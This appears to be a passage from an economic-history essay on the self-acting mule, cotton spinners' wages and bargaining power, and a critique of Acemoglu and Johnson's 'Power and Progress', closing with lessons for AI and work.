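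Neither Lazonick's explanation, based on supervision, nor Freifeld's, based on skill, covers how spinners and employers shared the gains from better machinery. They had worked out rules for this before the self-actor reached fine spinning, so minders had a model to follow. But M'Connel and Kennedy was an unusual firm. It had about 1,550 workers in 1838, while the median Manchester textile firm had fewer than 400, and it spun finer yarn than most of the industry. Its records contain little about the coarse-spinning towns where the self-actor arrived first.

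### The same machine abroad

Lazonick's 1981 article compares Oldham with Fall River, Massachusetts, another large spinning centre. If the self-actor itself had determined the balance of power, minders should have fared much the same in both places. Lazonick accepts that wages and cotton prices influenced which machines employers chose, but argues that their effect depended on relations between employers, minders and assistants in each place.

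Massachusetts mule spinners were expensive to employ. In 1891 they earned 32 per cent more per hour than Oldham minders and 174 per cent more than Oldham's big piecers; by 1897 the gaps were 44 and 203 per cent. Their employers increasingly turned to ring spinning, which twists and winds the yarn continuously and has no moving carriage. New England mill owners recommended the ring frame as a curb on the "obstreperous" workers who minded self-actors, much as Ure had recommended the self-actor to curb an earlier group of workers.

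The machine had evidently not made these men docile, nor did it make their jobs secure. Oldham's minders, working the same kind of mule, kept their positions for much longer. This suggests that institutions strongly influenced the outcome, but the market did too. In *New Answers To Old Questions*, Leunig attributes Lancashire's slow move to rings mainly to the fact that it made far more fine yarn than other countries and exported a lot of yarn, and mules suited both trades better. Demand from their employers' customers may therefore explain some of the Oldham minders' security.

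Mills with similar self-actors worked them at different speeds. German machines worked on the same principles as English ones and often came from English makers, but Schulze-Gaevernitz found about 2,000 spindles on a usual English pair of mules and 1,300 to 1,600 on a German pair. On 60s yarn, a Bolton mule completed a 66-inch stretch in 17.7 seconds, while one in Alsace, then part of Germany, took 22 seconds for 60 inches. Each Bolton spindle therefore produced about 37 per cent more yarn while running.

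### Jobs

Longer mules reduced the number of spinners a mill needed. A mill with 12,000 spindles needed about twenty spinners around 1833, when an average pair of mules had 596 spindles. It needed twelve with 1,000 spindles to a pair, and six with 2,000. Replacing a hand pair with a self-acting pair of the same length removed no spinner's post, because one man ran either, though he might still lose his post to a younger or cheaper minder.

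Employers were lengthening hand mules well before the self-actor was common. Chapman identifies strikes over lower piece rates on long mules at Hyde in 1824, Manchester in 1829, Ashton in 1830 and Glasgow in 1837, all of which the spinners lost. The Hyde strike may well be the one that led mill owners to approach Roberts. If so, the spinners were already resisting one labour-saving change, the longer mule, when their employers asked Roberts for another.

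Hand-mule spinners lost jobs in the 1830s and 1840s to several changes in machinery. In 1842 a writer named Kenworthy asked what would become of the thousands out of work, and listed "self-acting" alongside faster running and "double-decking", which meant coupling mules so that one man could run more spindles. Spinners of coarse and medium yarn faced the self-actor first, while spinners of fine yarn lost jobs mainly to longer hand mules. The industry was growing fast and creating new jobs, but a man dismissed in middle age had no guarantee of getting one. Mill owners with long mules could undersell those with short ones, so some owners of short mules secretly supported the spinners' resistance.

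By 1891 a typical pair of mules in Oldham and Bolton still had one spinner and two helpers, much the same crew as Maw and colleagues give for the early 1830s. Each person attended about 670 spindles, up from 200. Schulze-Gaevernitz credits the self-actor directly with only 15 to 20 per cent more yarn per spindle. Its larger effect on labour came later, as mules became too long for a man to push.

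### Pay

Chapman reprints weekly money wages that the statistician A. L. Bowley compiled for spinners in and around Manchester. Bowley estimated the 1824 figure for fine spinners from the years on either side.

| Yarn | 1824 | 1833 | 1841 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 38s 6d | 36s 9d | 31s 7d |
| Medium | 32s 0d | 28s 2d | 24s 7d |
| Coarse | 24s 0d | 22s 6d | 18s 11d |

Between 1824 and 1841 pay fell by 18 per cent for fine spinners, 23 per cent for medium and 21 per cent for coarse. Aurich and Dittmar connect the fall in hand-mule wages with the invention of the self-actor, which also brought in lower-paid jobs. But the machine can have caused only part of the fall. Half of the fall on medium yarn came before 1833, when few mills had self-actors, and fine spinners lost nearly as much as the others although the machine could not yet do their work. Longer mules were pushing down piece rates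 throughout the period, and 1841 was a year of depression. Coarse spinners displaced by the self-actor may have lowered pay in fine spinning by competing for work there, but nobody has measured by how much.

Later minders used their price lists to regain much of what had been lost. The Oldham list of 1876 gave them half the benefit when a mule ran faster than the standard speed. Piecers gained far less. If a piecer spent ten years at the job and a minder thirty, a pair of mules worked by a minder and two piecers would produce six trained piecers for every minder's job that opened. Some mills tried "joining", in which two adult spinners ran a pair of mules together, but Lazonick found that attempts by employers and piecers to break up the minder's system failed.

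### Bargaining power

The spinners' worst defeats came in 1829 and 1830, before the self-actor had taken over much of the trade. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, early historians of trade unions, thought cotton spinners' organisations were short-lived and had limited influence until 1850, though later historians have found more continuity. On either account, the union grew strongest after the self-actor had taken over the spinning of ordinary yarn, the reverse of what Ure had expected.

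By the 1880s the Amalgamated Association of Operative Cotton Spinners was arguing with employers about details of the minder's daily work. In its report for 1888, the union said that most disputes had once been about old machinery but were now about "bad work". That usually meant poor cotton, which broke more often and reduced a minder's piecework earnings. His piecers did much of the extra mending but had little say in the bargaining.

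## Does the episode show that power directs technology?

If mill owners wanted the self-actor to weaken their spinners, then the conflict between them helped decide which machine Roberts built. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue more generally that people can develop the same technical knowledge in many directions, that the powerful usually choose the direction, and that their choice does much to determine whether workers gain.

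### From productivity to wages

Acemoglu and Johnson argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. The belief assumes that a firm that becomes more productive will want to expand and so look for more workers, and that when many firms do this at once, they will bid up pay. Acemoglu and Johnson think either assumption can be wrong.

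The first can fail because employers hire according to marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add to output. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, and it can rise while marginal productivity falls. They illustrate this with an old joke about a factory of the future that employs only a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but the owner would lose almost nothing by dismissing the man, and so has no reason to raise his pay or hire another.

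The same thing can happen less absurdly. The average wage is always

wage = output per worker × labour's share of output

and in a competitive market it also equals marginal productivity. Suppose machines take over part of a job, raising output per worker from 100 to 120 but cutting labour's share from 60 to 45 per cent. The wage falls from 60 to 54, although each worker now produces a fifth more. In their 2024 paper on the economist David Ricardo, Acemoglu and Johnson point out that a common textbook model rules this out by holding labour's share fixed.

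The effect on workers therefore depends largely on whether a machine only automates existing tasks or also creates new ones. Employment in American carmaking grew from a few thousand in 1899 to more than 400,000 by the 1920s, partly because mass production needed new technical, clerical and design work. Automation can also help workers in a neighbouring trade. When machines made yarn cheap, the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to about 240,000 in 1820. Supermarket self-checkout replaces cashiers without creating new tasks for workers or making groceries much cheaper.

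The second link, from demand for workers to higher pay, depends on bargaining power. An employer who can coerce his workers, or who has no rivals for their labour, can keep the gains. So can one who makes unusually large profits, unless his workers can bargain for a share. American baseball teams were profitable in the 1950s, but players earned little until they found ways to bargain harder from the late 1960s.

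Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that nothing about technology's effect on workers is inevitable, because owners, managers and sometimes politicians choose which machines to develop, guided by their interests and vision of progress. They cite Britain's later history as evidence that the direction can change. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. They attribute this to industries such as railways that created new tasks, and to the growing power of unions and working-class voters.

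### What they take from the cotton mills

The early cotton industry is one of their main examples of the bandwagon failing. They report that the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton had fallen to 135 hours by 1825, before the self-actor succeeded commercially. Yet an unskilled British worker's pay bought about as much in the mid-1800s as it had fifty or a hundred years earlier.

To show how factory owners thought, Acemoglu and Johnson quote Ure on taking any task that needs dexterity away "as soon as possible from the cunning workman" and giving it to a mechanism that a child could oversee. They also quote his prediction that the factory system would become "the great minister of civilization", as an example of the optimism that they think blinded people of the period to its victims. The self-acting mule illustrates their thesis, and the first quotation describes the machine's aim exactly,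 but neither the mule nor Roberts appears in their account of these mills.

The episode also shows the danger of relying on Ure. Grown men kept the minder's job on the self-actor, so the child overseer was largely a figure of speech there, although Acemoglu and Johnson remark that he was "not just a figure of speech".

### How a threatened strike can sell a machine

An example with invented figures shows how bargaining power could influence the choice of a machine. A self-actor costs an owner an extra £100 a year and saves him £70 in wages, so he rejects it. He then estimates that each year there is a one-in-five chance of a strike that would cost him £200, and that the machine would remove this risk. Avoiding the strike is worth an average of £40 a year to him, which raises the machine's total benefit to £110 a year, so he buys it.

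| Situation | Wages saved | Strike loss avoided | Extra cost | Gain to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike expected | £70 | £0 | £100 | −£30 |
| One-in-five risk of a £200 strike | £70 | £40 | £100 | +£10 |
| Same risk, but spinners accept £15 less | £55 | £40 | £100 | −£5 |

In the last row, the spinners have heard about the machine and taken a pay cut of £15 a year to keep their jobs. The machine would now save less in wages, so it is no longer worth buying, and the owner is £15 a year better off without installing anything. The spinners could also have kept the machine out by convincing him that the risk of a strike was below 15 per cent, but a union would find it hard to make a promise not to strike believable.

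In the second row the owner pays £100 to replace £70 worth of labour. Part of his gain is real output that a strike would have prevented, but part may come only from avoiding the spinners' demands. Acemoglu and Johnson note in their bibliographic essay that firms may want more automation than is good for society when it lets them avoid paying high wages.

MacKenzie, drawing on work by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes a similar case in Chicago in the 1880s, when Cyrus McCormick II brought pneumatic moulding machines into his farm-machinery works to break the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings than the old process, and at a higher cost, so cheaper labour can't explain the purchase. The works abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

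There is no such clear case for the mule. If the threat of the self-actor held down spinners' pay before most mills had the machine, pay should have fallen furthest where it was a believable replacement. Bowley's figures show wages falling between 1824 and 1833 by 12 per cent for spinners of medium yarn, 6 per cent for coarse and 5 per cent for fine. The larger fall for medium than for fine yarn fits this explanation, but coarse yarn was the easiest for Roberts's machine to spin, and coarse spinners' pay fell little more than fine spinners' pay. Piece rates were also falling in those years because of longer hand mules, so any effect of the threat is hard to isolate.

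### When workers are strong

Acemoglu and Johnson say pay was low in the early factories because workers "were not organized and lacked political power". They say that British workers were not unionised at the time of the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and that unions for collective bargaining remained illegal in principle throughout the first half of the century. They are right about the vote, which fewer than one man in ten had before 1832. But mule spinners had unions even before the law changed in 1824.

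This mistake matters because it affects the direction of the argument. *Power and Progress* argues that strong unions help push technology towards machines that are good for workers. But if the story of Ashton's visits to Roberts is true, owners wanted to automate because their spinners were strong enough to stop the mills.

Acemoglu and Johnson's own theory allows for both effects of high wages. High wages give a firm a reason to replace the workers who earn them. But they also cite earlier work by Acemoglu in which firms that have to pay well find it profitable to make their workers more productive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the employer can avoid paying the wage by buying a machine. In 1824 the owners hoped they could. By the 1870s minders had price lists that covered self-actors too, and an owner in Oldham raised his profits by running the mules faster and sharing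 the gain with the minders.

Machinery can also cause conflict instead of resulting from it. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied threshing machines and rural riots in England in the 1830s. Adoption of the machines may have depended on how restless a place already was, so they used the share of heavy soil in each parish to isolate differences in adoption that did not. They found that the machines were an important cause of unrest, with a smaller effect where other work was available and a larger one where enclosure of common land had impoverished people.

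Their result makes the evidence from strikes and patents in textiles harder to interpret. If patents rose alongside strikes, owners may have sought machines in response to the strikes, or workers may have struck because they expected the machines. Both may have happened in the Hyde strike of 1824.

### What would count as proof

MacKenzie suggests that a historian could show that social relations shaped a machine's design by first finding that engineers could have built it differently, then asking why people chose the version they did. If no other design would have worked, the fact that this one suited employers proves little. MacKenzie also separates the pace of mechanisation from the design of the machines, since a strike might make owners mechanise sooner without changing the design.

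One of MacKenzie's examples is the automation of machine tools in the twentieth century, which the historian David Noble had studied. Engineers could use record-playback, in which the tool repeated a skilled machinist's movements, or numerical control, in which it followed a program. An engineer central to developing both told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control, while numerical control gave control to management. Noble suggests that this was why numerical control won.

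Roberts had no such choice in designing the quadrant, because the shape of the cop determines how the spindles must turn, whoever employs the spinner. Employers' power is more likely to have influenced the decision to stop the spinner guiding the winding by hand. An engineer might have tried to power the carriage's inward run but leave the spinner to guide the yarn, which would have reduced the spinner's physical effort while still requiring his skill. A letter from Ashton rejecting such a machine because it left the spinner in charge would be excellent evidence of that influence, but the story of his visits to Roberts contains nothing similar. The story supports an effect on the pace of invention, and perhaps on which operation Roberts tackled, but not on how his mechanism worked.

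The later mules meet MacKenzie's standard better. Employers could have bought machines that were more automatic, but they preferred ones on which a minder's inattention showed at once. Here, relations in the mill did influence the design, though employers wanted to supervise minders better, not to get rid of them. MacKenzie argues that employers have no reason to maximize control for its own sake, because control also costs money.

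The lack of a recorded alternative to Roberts's design in 1824 does not settle whether the design was technically necessary. MacKenzie warns that people with an interest in a design tend to call it necessary, and that engineers can become so used to one way of building things that they stop seeing others.

### Was there a menu?

Several reviewers of *Power and Progress* doubt that anyone chooses technology the way the book describes. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Book review*, asks where the "menu of technologies" is. He finds no case in the book where a union or government pushed a firm towards a different kind of technology to benefit workers. The American unions it praises asked in the 1960s for training on machines that employers had already chosen. Marcus Shera, in a review for the Independent Institute, adds that nobody can choose research from a menu, because an invention that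 helps workers may lead to one that replaces them. Computers, for example, made clerks and scientists more productive and later made AI possible.

Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, is more sympathetic. Caprettini thinks it "likely true" that several technological paths are possible, but wants more examples of paths that societies considered and didn't take.

The book's best answer is the research listed in its bibliographic essay, which finds that inventors respond to incentives in medicine, green energy, farming and British textiles. This research supports the idea that people can change the direction of technology, but whether workers' power can do so is a separate question.

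The history of the mule suggests treating the invention of a machine and the decision to buy it as separate questions. In 1824 mill owners had no working self-actor to choose. Once they did, they mostly chose between hand mules and self-actors according to the yarn they spun. The Factory Act of 1833 partly meets Smith's demand for a case of government influence, but it is an awkward example for Acemoglu and Johnson, because a law meant to protect workers encouraged mill owners in Preston to consider automation.

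In *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Sarewitz argues that calling technology a choice explains little without an account of who can choose and under what constraints. In the book's own examples, firms adopt worker-friendly technology when strong unions and scarce labour leave them no choice. Competition from rivals with longer mules constrained cotton masters in much the same way.

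Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that they mean a choice made by a whole society, through laws and institutions that bind every firm. A spinners' price list did this on a small scale by setting the same rates for competing mills. This is a good reply, but it makes the organised power of workers and voters the main explanation, which is close to what Sarewitz says.

### Who had power, and who gained?

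Smith also objects to the book's definition of power as "the ability of an individual or group to achieve explicit or implicit objectives". Under a definition this broad, power explains every outcome, because whoever got what they wanted must have been powerful, whether that was owners installing self-actors or minders keeping their jobs. The thesis can be tested only with signs of power that exist before the outcome, such as the right to vote, the legality of unions or the size of a strike fund. Acemoglu and Johnson do use such measures when they discuss Britain, and their argument is stronger there than when it relies on the general definition.

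Paul Seabright, an economist reviewing the book in the TLS (2023), points out that almost every technology helps some workers and replaces others, in proportions that are hard to predict. Ure, who knew the cotton trade well, expected the self-actor to make spinners docile, but its operators ended up with a strong union. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that most technologies have mixed effects, and say the danger comes when automation outweighs new tasks across the economy. But if even the buyers of a machine can't foresee whom it will favour, their power to choose it doesn't give them control over its effects.

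Slow productivity growth is a rival explanation for stagnant wages. Smith quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimated that between 1770 and 1820 real wages rose by about 12 per cent and output per worker by about 16 per cent. On those figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, with little need to invoke power. Acemoglu and Johnson can fairly answer that in cotton, productivity soared and many workers still lost out. But however much power an owner had over his spinners, competition passed much of the gain to people who bought yarn and cloth. By Acemoglu and Johnson's own account, the real price of cotton yarn fell to about a fifteenth of its earlier level.

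### The lesson for AI

Acemoglu and Johnson applied this history to AI in 2024, relying mainly on evidence about handloom weavers. Ricardo had told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he published a chapter retracting this view. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind. A weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while a cotton factory worker's stayed at about 120 pence.

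The power loom cannot account for all of that fall. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was also easy to learn and cheap to take up, so the earlier boom had attracted thousands of newcomers who then competed for work.

Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that AI could raise average productivity while lowering the demand for many people's work. Workers are unlikely to share the gains if firms use AI mainly to automate jobs and monitor staff, but the gains are more likely to spread if firms use it to create new tasks and give workers better information for solving problems. In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, they say that the large AI companies overwhelmingly favour automation, and they call for limits on data collection and workplace surveillance.

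In May 2026 the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson helped to lead, repeated the argument in *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, again using the weavers as its example. It added that even if AI creates new tasks, workers will need political and bargaining power to secure their share.

Mule spinners had more of that power than handloom weavers, and their history only partly supports the advice. Organisation helped them keep their jobs and, later, claim a share of the gains from faster machines. It also seems to have made them the workers their employers most wanted to replace. If a modern profession can stop its employers' business, those employers have a similar reason to pay for AI, even if the AI costs more than the wages it saves.
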